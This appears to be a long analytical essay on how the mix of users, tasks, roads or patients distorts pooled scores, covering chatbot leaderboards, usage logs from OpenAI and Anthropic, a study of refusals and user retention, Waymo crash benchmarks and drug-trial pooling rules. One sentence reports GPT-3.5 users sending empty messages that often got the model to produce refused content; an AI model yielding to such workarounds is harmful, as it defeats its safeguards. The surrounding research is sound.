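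Polish has nearly twice as many votes as Chinese, though Chinese has far more speakers. An evaluator could reweight these votes by language, but not by age or country. An English prompt may come from Nigeria or the United States, so the published votes cannot support a ranking for either country.

The French government runs a similar site, compar:IA, whose voters are at least mostly from one language community. According to *compar:IA* (2026), they tend to be already interested in AI or digital tools, partly because the organisers promote the site through schools and institutions. The site's presentation may also encourage questions about French culture that people would seldom ask otherwise. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which covers about 137,000 of the site's votes, points out that rankings based on such votes do not directly measure accuracy and that voters may respond to how a reply is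 presented as well as to its substance.

Who votes matters little unless voters' preferences differ. Votes on Arena suggest that preferences vary with language, though this evidence is weaker than it first appears. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) used about 89,000 decisive votes in 116 languages to rank 52 models, overall and within each language group. Grok 4 was among the top five overall but last in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa. Under the pooled ranking, the winner had a predicted chance of at least 70% in only about a tenth of votes, while rankings for single languages seemed to predict votes much better.

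However, Moondra and colleagues fitted rankings to groups with as few as 50 votes, in which the average model appears about twice, and then tested each ranking on the votes it was fitted to. This would make small groups appear to have strong and distinctive preferences even if everyone agreed. Rankings fitted to random groups of votes showed smaller gaps between models. If those groups were equally small, this suggests that language has some real effect. Arena also tends to pair models of similar strength, so many votes would be hard to predict anyway.

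The individual reversals Khalaf and colleagues report have the same weakness. English-language voters preferred Claude Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, while those voting in Chinese, Russian and Polish preferred Gemini. But the Chinese result comes from 5 comparisons, the Russian from 10 and the Polish from 17, and the researchers picked this pair as the most extreme of 253. Testing each ranking on new votes in the same language would show how much of the variation is real.

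Khalaf and colleagues also propose a way to avoid choosing a target population. They look for a mixture of models, rather than a single best one, that does as well as possible in whichever language group it does worst. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the outright winner on the pooled votes, but the mixture also includes DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. This method protects small groups but doesn't estimate what any real population prefers.

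A self-selected crowd can also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of voters who called both replies bad rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. A changing mix of voters contributed to the rise, as newcomers were harsher on their first recorded vote than earlier arrivals had been. Individual voters also grew harsher, by 1.9 points a month. The study could identify voters only by network address, so some of these "individuals" may be several people. It controlled for the language and difficulty of prompts but did not have their text, and people may have started to ask harder questions in ways that the difficulty labels miss.

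Votes on which reply was better were more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. HUMAINE's ranking also uses comparisons, so it is probably less affected by this drift than ratings from a panel that asks whether each reply is acceptable. Knowing the participants' ages and countries would not prevent drift in those ratings, because the same people can become stricter. Chen and colleagues used verdicts on other unchanged models to correct for the drift, which reduced the average trend from 1.4 points a month to 0.2. A regional panel could do the same by including the same few unchanged models in each round.

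## Records from AI systems in use

Because a service's logs cover the people who use it, rather than those a researcher invited to a panel, they are the natural source for each user group's share in a regional result. Since 2025, two large developers have published country-level summaries of their logs. The summaries describe in some detail who uses the systems and for what, but contain much less about how well the systems served those users.

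### Who uses ChatGPT

OpenAI's Signals statistics describe individual accounts on its chatbot, ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), the number of weekly users has grown on every continent since July 2023, and fastest in Africa and Asia. It has also grown faster in countries that rank lower on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of income, schooling and life expectancy.

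OpenAI measures this growth against each region's own number of users in July 2023, so a steep line can belong to a region that still has few users. Suppose one region grows from 1 million users to 10 million and another from 50 million to 150 million. The first has grown tenfold and the second threefold, but the first region's share of their combined users has risen only from 2% to 6%. Relative growth shows which regions are gaining weight in a pooled score, but not how much.

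Country rankings have a similar limit. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) ranks countries by messages per person. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, Haiti rose from 91st to 82nd and Japan from 43rd to 35th. A small rise in messages per person can move a country up a few places if the countries ranked near it have similar figures.

The figures on users within countries are more useful for reweighting. People who write mainly in a language other than English now make up over half of ChatGPT's active users. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), with data to June 2026, finds that people over 35 send a growing share of messages in almost every country. Their share rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year in France and Czechia, but only slightly in most of Southeast Asia. Judging by first names, the balance between men and women has also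 shifted. Users with typically feminine names did not overtake those with typically masculine names in number of messages sent until the summer of 2025, and they now send a little over half.

India differs from the world average on all of these traits except perhaps language, which its profile does not cover. The figures below come from OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026), whose charts end in November 2025.

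| | India | World |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from users aged 18–24 | Just under half | About a third |
| Messages about work | About 35% | About 30% |
| Typically masculine names | A little under 60% of users | A little under half of messages |

The last row compares a figure for users with a figure for messages, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the table shows. Users in India also ask about coding nearly three times as often as users in the median country.

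Shifts of this size produce only modest mix effects unless the system performs very differently across the groups. If ChatGPT succeeded 10 points less often with users aged 18 to 24 than with everyone else, India's score would be about 1.5 points below the world's because its users are younger. France's 10-point shift away from that age group would raise its score by 1 point in a year. Gaps as large as the 26 points that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found for one model would have a much larger effect, but only if such gaps exist among real users.

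The mix of requests also changes as people gain experience and as the product changes. Six months after signing up, ChatGPT users send 50% more messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first month. Users in a region where most accounts are new would therefore send different requests from users in a region where most are old, even if the two groups were otherwise alike. OpenAI's release of a new image generator in April 2026 probably changed the mix too. After the release, the share of messages that involve images, audio or video reached 7.8% worldwide and exceeded 10% in Brazil and Colombia.

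OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers messages up to September 2026, leaves out business accounts and the coding tool Codex, and OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use. The June release also leaves out everyone under 18, so a surge in homework from schools would barely show up in it. Age is known only for users who stated it, and OpenAI guesses gender from names, which is more accurate in some countries than in others.

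An evaluator can take the weights from Signals but must get the stratum scores elsewhere, because Signals contains no results on accuracy or safety. The weights and scores have to describe the same people, so a test of a company's business product needs weights from business accounts.

### What each country asks of Claude

Anthropic publishes a similar series, the Economic Index, about its model Claude. For *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) sampled a million conversations from August 2025 and compared each country's share of use with its share of the working-age population.

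| Country | Share of all use | Use relative to working-age population |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 21.6% | 3.62 |
| India | 7.2% | 0.27 |
| South Korea | 3.7% | 3.73 |
| United Kingdom | 3.2% | 2.67 |

Dividing the first column by the second gives each country's weight if countries were weighted by population instead of traffic. The United States would fall from 22% of a pooled score to 6%, and India would rise from 7% to about 27%. The choice of weights could therefore change a pooled result for Claude a good deal, even if the stratum scores stayed the same.

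Users in different countries also ask for different things. Coding made up over half of India's conversations, compared with about a third worldwide. Brazilian users asked for translation and language lessons 6.4 times as often as the world average and for legal help 5 times as often. Americans were more likely than average to ask about cooking, job applications and medical matters.

Appel and colleagues suggest that coding dominates where few people have adopted Claude, and that use then spreads to other tasks. The evidence for this as a general rule is weak. Among countries with at least 200 conversations in the sample, adoption explained less than 1% of the variation in coding's share, and the slope was not statistically significant (p = 0.385). India's large software industry is a simpler explanation for its coding share. However, the regression counts every country equally, and a share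 of one third estimated from 200 conversations has a standard error of over 3 percentage points, so noise may hide a real pattern.

A later report, Anthropic (2026), sorted a million conversations from November 2025 by purpose. The share for coursework was highest in the poorest countries, while the share for personal use was highest in rich ones. This fits the idea that early users in poorer countries come with a specific need. Another possible explanation is that free accounts suit homework better than professional programming.

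The date of a sample also affects results. In Anthropic's June 2026 report, which uses continuously sampled conversations, personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, most sharply in high-income countries. Questions about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US tax return deadline, as on an average day in May. An evaluator who samples one country on a Tuesday and another on a Sunday could mistake a difference between days for a difference between countries. Sampling whole weeks removes the weekend effect, but not the effects of school terms, tax seasons and holidays, which fall at different times in different countries.

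### Delegation after adjusting for tasks

Anthropic also records how people work with Claude. It separates *automation*, in which a user hands over a task and mostly waits for the result, from *augmentation*, in which the user learns, asks for feedback or works through the task with Claude. Appel and colleagues report that automation is more common in countries with low adoption, even after controlling for the mix of tasks.

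Without that control, the comparison would be hard to interpret. Suppose people everywhere automate 60% of coding conversations and 35% of the rest. A country where coding makes up 55% of use would have an automation rate of 48.8%, and one where it makes up 33% would have a rate of 43.3%. The 5.5-point gap comes entirely from the mix of tasks and would disappear if both rates were standardised to the same mix. The gap between real countries remained after the adjustment, so differences in the recorded tasks cannot fully explain it.

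People in low-adoption countries may prefer to delegate, or their tasks may differ from tasks with the same label elsewhere. Anthropic points out that a conversation labelled as debugging could mean fixing a small error in one function or overhauling an entire program. If India's coding conversations contain more self-contained jobs, such as building a web page from scratch, that unrecorded difference in tasks would look like a difference in behaviour even after the adjustment. Indian users do ask for complete web applications about twice as often as the world average. Finer task labels would help to distinguish the two explanations.

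In the November data, Anthropic found the same association between adoption and augmentation across countries, but it was not statistically significant across American states. Either something other than adoption drives the international pattern, or the states are too few and too similar to show it.

Changes to the classifier also complicate comparisons over time. The share of conversations in which users handed over a complete task with little discussion rose from 27% in the first report to 39% in August 2025, then fell to 32% by November. Between the first report and August, Anthropic replaced the version of Claude that classifies the conversations. When Appel and colleagues reran the August data with the older classifier, automation made up 45% of conversations instead of 49%. The rise remained and appeared across many kinds of occupation, so a change in task mix is an unlikely cause.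 But changing the classifier alone moved the automation share by 4 points, about as much as many of the regional differences that researchers would look for.

The June 2026 report breaks down another gap, much as Kitagawa's formula does. On a five-point scale, users gave Claude 0.37 points more freedom to make decisions in Claude Code, a programming tool, than in ordinary chat and Cowork, a product for office tasks. About two thirds of this gap came from users delegating more when they wanted the same kind of output, and about one third came from a different mix of outputs. The products also differ in how often they use each model. Opus, Anthropic's most capable line at the time, served 54% of Claude Code sessions and 10% of chat and Cowork sessions. Among conversations served by the smaller Sonnet models, the gap was 0.26 points, so the choice of model does not account for most of it.

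Anthropic's country figures combine free and paid accounts, and paying customers can use stronger models. If richer countries have more paying users, a comparison between countries is partly a comparison between models. An evaluator would need to record which model answered each request and compare countries only on requests answered by the same model.

### Task success by country

In its report on the November data, Anthropic measured success in ordinary use and related it to geography, which developers rarely do. Claude read each conversation and judged whether the task had been completed. By this measure, 67% of conversations on Anthropic's consumer service were successful. The rate was 78% for help with everyday personal matters and 61% for software development.

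At those two rates, replacing personal matters with software development in 20% of a country's conversations would lower its success rate by 3.4 points, even if Claude handled both topics as well as before.

The report plots each country's success rate against the years of education a reader would need to understand its users' prompts, but does not discuss any single country's rate. Countries whose users wrote more advanced prompts had lower success rates. Among American states the association ran the other way, but it was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. Anthropic suggests that educated populations may attempt harder tasks, which would make the international pattern a mix effect. Because the two patterns run in opposite directions, a relationship found between countries may not hold for regions within one country, or for individual people.

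Both plots have unadjusted and adjusted versions. The adjustment controls for income per person, the shares of work and coursework, the estimated length of tasks, and several measures of how users interact with Claude. This is weaker than standardisation because it compares countries' averages, not the same kinds of request across countries. Two countries can have the same average task length even if users in one send only medium-length tasks and users in the other send a mix of very short and very long ones. Some of the controls, such as how far users automate their tasks, may also depend on how well Claude works in a country, so adjusting for them could remove part of the difference an evaluator wants to find.

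Claude's grading is another weak point. Anthropic compared Claude's judgements with a researcher's on a small set of conversations that users had chosen to submit as feedback, and claims only that the measure is directionally accurate. Claude may also make more errors in some languages than in others, as the judge in the multilingual tests did, and adjusting for tasks would not reveal this difference.

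The figures provide no information about safety because, before the analysis, Anthropic removed conversations that its systems had flagged as possible violations. It also removed the Seychelles and Wyoming, where abusive traffic made up a large fraction of use on the sampling dates. A few unusual users can evidently dominate the mix of use in a small region.

People also choose which tasks to bring to Claude. If they avoid tasks they expect it to fail, the success rate will overstate what it can do. Anthropic notes that a better model may not raise the rate, because users may respond by bringing harder versions of the same tasks. An evaluator could separate changes in the model from changes in the requests by keeping a fixed set of requests from each country, running every new model on it, and reporting the results alongside the figures from live traffic.

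### How users respond to the same model's refusals

When success rates in logs differ, it is usually unclear whether the users or their requests caused the difference. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, gets closer to an experiment by using the randomness in chatbots' replies. A chatbot normally picks each word partly by chance, so it can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer the same prompt in another. For example, ten conversations in the data opened with the same request for a cartoon episode in which a girl hypnotises her cousin. GPT-4 Turbo refused nine times and answered once.

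Kireyev used English conversations from two public collections, including WildChat, the source of the prompt-shift experiments described earlier. The method has four steps:

- A language model labels the first reply in each conversation as a refusal or an answer.
- A second model turns the opening prompt into a list of 1,024 numbers that represent its content, and a moderation tool adds a score for how risky it is.
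- Conversations with almost no risk are dropped, because refusals there are rare.
- The analysis compares how often users continued after a refusal with how often they continued after an answer to a similar prompt.

For the last step, Kireyev matched pairs of nearly identical prompts, but took the main estimate from a method that uses every remaining conversation. This method estimates each prompt's chance $e$ of a refusal and gives each answered conversation an importance weight of $e/(1-e)$, so that the weighted answered prompts resemble the refused ones. It also predicts how likely the user was to continue, which corrects some of the errors in the estimated chances of refusal.

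The adjustment can make a large difference. For Koala, an early open chatbot, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal in the raw data, but only 3 points after adjustment. Most of the raw gap arose because people who send risky prompts tend to stop early whatever reply they get.

The table gives the main WildChat estimates, as the change in the percentage of users who continued.

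| Model and release | Sample | Effect of a refusal, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Risk-enriched | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | Risk-enriched | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | Risk-enriched | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | General | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Risk-enriched | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
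| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | General | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | Risk-enriched | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, April 2025 | Risk-enriched | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |

The two rows for GPT-4o are the most relevant to regional results, because the model and the website were the same in both. Kireyev concludes that how much a refusal counts against a model depends partly on the users. But the two samples' intervals overlap, and if the samples are independent, the 4.7-point difference between them is about 1.8 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The order is reversed for GPT-4o mini, although neither of its estimates is distinguishable from zero.

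The general and enriched samples also differ less than their names suggest. Kireyev removed the low-risk conversations from both before making any estimates. After that, the general sample had a slightly higher median risk score than the enriched one, 0.18 against 0.14. Both samples came from the same site in overlapping months, so it is unclear which users or prompts would explain the gap. Dividing one large sample by a recorded trait, such as how often a person had used the site before, would be a clearer test.

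GPT-3.5 provides better evidence that results depend on who the users are. Its users seemed 8.2 points *more* likely to continue after a refusal, with an interval from −5.9 to +22.2. Among those who continued by typing something, 78% repeated the refused request or tried to get around the refusal. Many others sent an empty message, which made the model respond again and often produced the refused content. The estimate fell to 1.9 points when Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, so a few thousand persistent people can make refusals appear to keep users interested.

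The same caution applies to the shrinking negative effect of refusals in the first three rows. WildChat used each GPT-4 release in a different period between April 2023 and May 2024. Later models may have refused more tactfully, or the site's later users may have minded refusals less, and these data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

All the estimates assume that nothing other than the prompt's content and risk score affects both whether the model refuses and whether the user continues. For GPT-4o's general sample, a hidden factor would have to roughly triple the odds of a refusal between matched prompts to overturn the result, so the result is fairly robust. The refusal labels are less reliable for some models. In the general sample, a second judge disagreed with 82% of the refusals the first judge found for GPT-4o mini, probably because that model often declines part of a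 request and helps with the rest.

The GPT-4o version is over two years old, and the newest model in the study dates from April 2025. Kireyev advises against applying the magnitudes to consumer products, because both collections drew many enthusiasts and testers. The only data the method needs is a company's own logs, so a developer could apply it to a current model country by country. The developer would also need a refusal judge that works in each language, because the judge in the Japanese tests counted refusals so badly.

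### When badly served users leave

So far, the mix of users has affected the results. The results can also affect the mix, because people whom a system serves badly may stop using it. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) set out a model of this in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. Let $n_k$ be the expected number of users in group $k$, $\ell_k$ the system's average error for them, and $b_k$ the number of newcomers in each period. The number in the next period is

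$$n'_k = n_k\,\nu(\ell_k) + b_k,$$

where $\nu$ is the share of users who stay, which falls as errors rise. If the error stays constant, the group settles at $b_k/(1-\nu(\ell_k))$ users.

Suppose South has 1,000 users who write in English and 1,000 who write in other languages, and everyone sends the same number of requests. The system succeeds on 90% of English requests and 60% of the others. Each month, 95% of the users who write in English and 80% of the rest stay, and 50 new people join each group.

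| | Start | After 6 months | After 12 months | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English users | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Other users | 1,000 | 447 | 302 | 250 |
| South's score | 75.0% | 80.7% | 83.0% | 84.0% |

South's score rises by 9 points because three quarters of the users the system served worst have left. The system has not improved for anyone. This is the reverse of South's decline in the first section.

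Retraining can make the loss of users worse if the developer optimises the system for current traffic, because English now counts for more. Suppose the new version succeeds on 92% of English requests and 50% of the others, and monthly retention changes to 96% and 75%. The groups then settle at 1,250 and 200 users, and South's score rises again, to 86.2%. Standardised to the original even mix, the score has fallen from 75% to 71%. Hashimoto and colleagues show that training for the lowest average error can produce this cycle even when a system starts out serving both groups about equally well. They propose training for the worst-served group above a chosen size, which does not require knowing who belongs to it.

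A simpler defence is to publish the number of active users in each stratum next to its score, which would expose the departures. A score with a fixed mix would also expose them. Counts of active users can still hide departures when many new users join. In the example, if 200 people a month joined the second group instead of 50, its size would stay at 1,000 while a fifth of its members left every month. OpenAI's growth figures have this limitation because they show arrivals minus departures, so fast growth in poorer countries is compatible with high or low retention there.

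Kireyev's estimates bear on only one link in this model. They suggest that a refusal, one kind of bad experience, made users of several models less likely to send another message, but they don't measure whether those users returned. Someone who abandons a conversation may start a new one a minute later. In one of Kireyev's matched pairs, the same prompt came from the same network address in two conversations within a month, and only the conversation in which GPT-4 Turbo answered it continued. Counting the other as a lost user would be a mistake. Continuing a conversation doesn't show that a user will return either, since someone may argue with a refusal for ten messages and never come back.

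The effect on a whole population may also be small. In GPT-4o's general sample, the model refused 9.3% of the opening prompts that remained after filtering. Each refusal made an early end to the conversation 7.6 percentage points more likely, so refusals ended about 0.7% of the conversations early. Departures would shift a regional mix as in the table only if they accumulated over months and were clearly more common in one group. Kireyev's data don't record whether users returned to the service and don't compare languages or regions. A developer can measure both by following new accounts in each stratum and recording how often the system failed them at the start and how many are still active after one, three and six months.

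### Crash rates matched to where the cars drove

Self-driving taxis present the same problem, except that the mix of roads varies instead of the mix of users. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs them in several American cities, compares its crash rate with that of human drivers. Its cars drive mostly on busy city streets, where people crash more often per mile than on quiet suburban roads, so the average human crash rate for the surrounding county is the wrong benchmark.

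*Dynamic Benchmarks* (2024), a paper by Waymo researchers, divides each county into small areas and averages the human crash rates in them, weighting each area by its share of Waymo's miles. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 outside it, and do 30% of their driving in the centre. Their overall rate is then 3.2. If Waymo does 80% of its driving in the centre, the human rate weighted by Waymo's miles is 5.2. A Waymo rate of 2.6 would be 19% below 3.2 but 50% below 5.2.

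The real adjustments were smaller than in this example but still substantial. With data from over 20 million miles, matching by place changed the human crash rate as follows, depending on the severity of the crash:

- in San Francisco, by +10% to +47%
- in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, by +12% to +20%
- in Los Angeles, by −7% to +34%

The available data allowed matching by time of day only in San Francisco, where it changed the human rate by −2% to +16%. Most of these corrections favour Waymo because they raise the human rate it is compared with.

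In a later paper, also from Waymo, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025 with benchmarks matched by location. With the cities pooled, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with injuries, with deployed airbags and with serious injuries than the benchmark. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, with 96% fewer injury crashes (95% interval 87% to 99%).

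This is indirect standardisation, so a larger reduction in Phoenix than in Los Angeles would not show that the cars drive better in Phoenix. A pooled reduction, calculated from total crashes and total expected crashes, gives the most weight to cities where Waymo drives the most miles on the most dangerous streets.

The comparison also depends on how crashes are counted. Human rates come from police reports, which miss many minor collisions, while federal rules require Waymo to report even small ones. Researchers can raise the human rate to correct for this, but the size of the correction is uncertain. Serious crashes are harder to miss, but they are rare, so results for a single city remain imprecise for a long time.

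Even after matching the roads, evaluators must choose which human drivers to compare against. The benchmark includes people who were drunk, tired or speeding, and it estimates how many crashes average drivers would have over the same miles. A city deciding between robotaxis and professional taxi drivers needs the professional drivers' crash rate on the same streets, which may be lower than the benchmark.

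## How drug trials decide which regions to pool

Waymo pooled its cities partly because serious crashes are too rare for one city to give a precise result. Drug companies have the same problem. A trial of a heart drug may need nearly 20,000 patients, so companies run one trial across dozens of countries and ask each country's regulator to accept the result. Each regulator must then decide whether the average over all those countries applies to patients in its own country. Regulators have written rules for this decision, and one large trial shows what happens when a country's result differs from the average.

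### The E17 guideline

The main rules are in *General Principles for Planning and Design of Multi-Regional Clinical Trials* (2017), known as E17. It is a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and the industry agree on technical standards.

E17 is about the *treatment effect*, which is the difference or ratio between the outcomes of a trial's two groups of patients, called *arms*. Patients are randomly assigned to an arm; one gets the new drug, and the other gets a placebo or an older drug. A company plans its trial on the assumption that the effect applies to the whole target population, then recruits enough patients in each region to check.

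The effect can vary with *intrinsic factors* of the patient, such as genes, age, body weight and organ function, and with *extrinsic factors* in the patient's surroundings, such as diet, medical practice, other medicines and access to care. ICH treats region as a stand-in for these factors. In one of its illustrations, a drug works better in severe disease, and some regions have a larger share of severe cases. The drug then seems to work better in those regions, although equally ill patients respond alike everywhere. This is a mix effect caused by severity rather than language.

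A factor can account for a regional difference only if it is unevenly spread across regions and also changes the treatment's effect, as Zhang, Long and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Workflow for Evaluating Regional Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Multi-Regional Clinical Trials*. These are close to the two conditions for a Simpson reversal. In their simulated trial of 500 patients, the estimated effect was 0.13 in one region and 0.62 in the other because a trait that strengthened the effect was more common in the second. An analyst who hadn't recorded that trait couldn't have explained the difference.

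ICH describes two ways to pool:

- *Pooled regions* are whole regions that a company merges because their patients are similar enough in the factors relevant to the disease or drug. ICH's example is the United States and Canada, which have similar medical practices and use similar additional medicines.
- *Pooled subpopulations* bring together similar patients from several regions, such as Hispanic people in North and South America, or people with the same gene variant.

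The company has to define and justify its pools in the trial protocol, before there are any results. Otherwise, it could hide any weak result by merging it with a strong one. For example, a drug might lower blood pressure by 5 mmHg more than a placebo overall, but by only 1 in Japan and by 6 in South Korea. If the two countries have equal numbers of patients, pooling them gives 3.5, which is much closer to the overall effect than Japan's result is. ICH does allow a company to change its pools during the trial if new data on patients' initial traits justify it, but the company must discuss the change with regulators and make it without knowing who received which treatment.

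### Dividing the patients among regions

ICH lists five ways to allocate patients and is openly sceptical of three of them.

| Allocation | How it works | ICH's view |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | By region size and how common the disease is | Quick, but some regions may get too few patients and others may dominate |
| Equal | The same number in each region | Best for comparing regions, but recruitment may be slow |
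| Preservation of effect | Enough patients to preserve a set fraction of the overall effect in a region | Impractical if many regions require it |
| Local significance | Enough for a statistically significant result in each region | Impractical, and undermines the reason for a joint trial |
| Fixed minimum | A set number in a region | Not recommended without a scientific reason for the number |

The ICH E17 guideline recommends a balance between proportional and equal allocation of patients across regions, with no region large enough to dominate the outcome. Rare diseases and local epidemics are exceptions, because one region may have most of the patients.

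Zhu and Hou, in *Advancing the Implementation of ICH E17*, give a hypothetical example from cancer. East Asia has about 45% of the world's patients with the cancer but only about 17% of those who could use the drug, because the drug is only for tumours with a certain mutation, which is much rarer there. The plan gives East Asia roughly 20% of the places in the trial, North America and Europe about 65%, Africa 3% and everywhere else 15%. (These round figures add up to slightly more than 100%.) Allocating places by the number of cancer patients would have matched the trial to everyone with the cancer rather than to the patients who could use the drug.

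China is to supply at least half of the East Asian patients, or about 10% of the trial. That may be enough patients to describe China's results, but it is too few to tell reliably whether the drug works differently there, as the calculation below shows.

### Checking consistency afterwards

ICH defines consistency as the absence of *clinically relevant* differences in effect, so a small but statistically significant difference need not count against pooling. The company should plan the consistency check in advance. It can plot each region's effect with its confidence interval, adjust for patients' traits, or test whether the effect depends on region (an *interaction test*). ICH warns that interaction tests often have very little power to detect differences.

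If a relevant difference between regions appears, the company first examines factors it had expected to vary between regions and to influence the outcome or the drug's effect. It then examines other factors known to influence the course of the disease. If a difference remains, it searches more widely and may use data from other trials. ICH advises more confidence in a regional difference if it has a biological explanation and recurs in other outcomes or other trials of the drug.

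Explaining why a drug's effect differs between regions is harder than detecting the difference. Zhang and colleagues observe that a trial can usually show fairly reliably which traits differ between regions, but seldom has enough patients to show which traits change the effect. They therefore allow the conclusion, among others, that the difference is mainly due to chance. When a region is too small to give a reliable estimate, ICH suggests further pooling or a weighted average of the region's result and the overall result.

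### Japan's 50% criterion

Preservation of effect has a well-known form in Japan. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Basic principles on Global Clinical Trials* (2007) encouraged companies to include Japanese patients in global trials, because new drugs were reaching Japan years late. It offers two methods for deciding how many to include. For Method 1, let $D_{\text{all}}$ be the difference between drug and placebo in the whole trial and $D_{\text{Japan}}$ the difference among Japanese patients. The company recruits enough people in Japan that

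$$\Pr\!\left(\frac{D_{\text{Japan}}}{D_{\text{all}}} > \pi\right) \ge 0.8,$$

where $\pi$ should generally be at least 0.5. In other words, there should be at least an 80% chance that the effect observed in Japan is more than half the overall effect.

The probability is easy to work out if the true effect is the same everywhere. Call that effect $\delta$, the standard error of the overall result $e$, and Japan's share of the patients $f$. Japan's own result has variance $e^2/f$. Its covariance with the overall result is $e^2$, because the Japanese patients are part of both. The quantity $D_{\text{Japan}} - \pi D_{\text{all}}$ therefore has mean $(1-\pi)\delta$ and variance $e^2(1/f - 2\pi + \pi^2)$, and it is positive with probability

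$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(1-\pi)\,\delta/e}{\sqrt{1/f-2\pi+\pi^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. (This ignores the tiny chance that the overall result favours the placebo.) In a trial with a 90% chance of finding the overall effect at the usual 5% level, $\delta/e$ is about 3.24.

If the blood-pressure drug's true effect is 5 mmHg in every country and patients vary with a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, the trial needs about 380 people. With 76 of them in Japan, $f$ is 0.2 and the formula gives $\Phi(1.62/2.06)$, a probability of 78%. To reach 80%, Japan would need about 22% of the patients, which is close to the ministry's figure of about 20%. If Japan supplied only 10%, the trial would have to grow to about 950 people to reach the same 80%.

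The same arithmetic gives the chance that Japan would miss the 50% mark if the drug worked as well there as elsewhere, and the chance if it had no effect there but its full effect elsewhere.

| Patients in Japan, out of 380 | Misses the mark although the effect is the same | Misses the mark when the drug does nothing in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| 76 (20%) | 22% | 74% |
| 38 (10%) | 30% | 68% |
| 19 (5%) | 36% | 64% |

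With 19 patients, a miss is less than twice as likely for a useless drug as for one that works, so it is only weak evidence that the drug doesn't work. An interaction test gives fewer false alarms but overlooks more real differences. Even with 76 Japanese patients, it would detect a complete lack of effect in Japan only about a quarter of the time.

Pooling four countries that each have 5% of the patients would reduce the chance of missing the threshold from 36% for each country alone to 22% for the pooled region. This gain depends on the four countries being alike, which the pooled result can't confirm.

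Method 2 requires at least an 80% chance that every region's result favours the drug. In a trial with three regions and 90% power, the chance is about 91% if the regions are the same size and 80% if two of them have only 15% of the patients each. The chance falls quickly as regions are added, to about 19% with ten equal regions, even though the drug works equally well in all ten.

The ministry intended both methods for planning a trial, and failing to meet their criteria doesn't lead to automatic rejection. If the Japanese result differs markedly, the company must investigate why and may need to run another trial.

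### Ticagrelor in the United States

PLATO, published in 2009, is the best-known trial in which one country's result differed from the average. It compared ticagrelor, then a new drug against blood clots, with the older clopidogrel in 18,624 patients in 43 countries who had gone to hospital with a heart attack or a related condition. The investigators counted heart attacks, strokes and deaths from vascular causes. The table takes the overall interval from *A new paradigm shift in antithrombotic therapy*, the US event rates from Krumholz (2012), *An Inconvenient Finding*, and the US interval from Brophy and Gelman, *Rethinking approaches to analysis of global randomised controlled trials*. The hazard ratio compares how quickly events occurred in the two groups, and a value below 1 favours ticagrelor.

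| | Events, ticagrelor | Events, clopidogrel | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.84 | 0.77–0.92 |
| 1,413 US patients | 11.9% | 9.5% | 1.27 | 0.92–1.75 |

Outside the United States, ticagrelor cut the risk by 19%. Krumholz reports a p-value of 0.01 for the difference between the US and the rest of the world.

Chance could plausibly explain the US result. The investigators had planned to check 31 variables for differences in effect, and 31 independent tests at the 5% level would produce one or two false positives on average. Region was one of the 31, and North America stood out at p = 0.045. The investigators singled out the United States only afterwards. They put the chance of a result that favoured clopidogrel in the US and ticagrelor elsewhere at 1 in 10. The width of the US confidence interval gives about the same figure, assuming Americans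 benefited as much as everyone else. But both figures cover any US hazard ratio above 1. The chance of a US ratio as high as the observed 1.27 is below 1%, though the chance that at least one of the 43 countries would look this bad is higher.

Schou and Marschner (2014), in *Methods for Exploring Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Subgroup Analysis*, use the PLATO trial to show how observed differences between regions can be compared with those expected by chance. Under Japan's criterion, a country with the US share of the data would miss the 50% mark about 29% of the time even if its true effect were no different.

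The rival explanation is aspirin, which patients took alongside either drug. According to *The PARTHENON Clinical Development Program*, 53.6% of US patients typically took at least 300 mg of aspirin a day, compared with 1.7% elsewhere. Among Americans on these high doses, the hazard ratio was 1.62 (0.99 to 2.64). Among those on 100 mg or less, it was 0.73 (0.40 to 1.33), similar to the result in other countries. If aspirin was the cause, the American result was a mix effect, and ticagrelor would work in the US for patients on low-dose aspirin.

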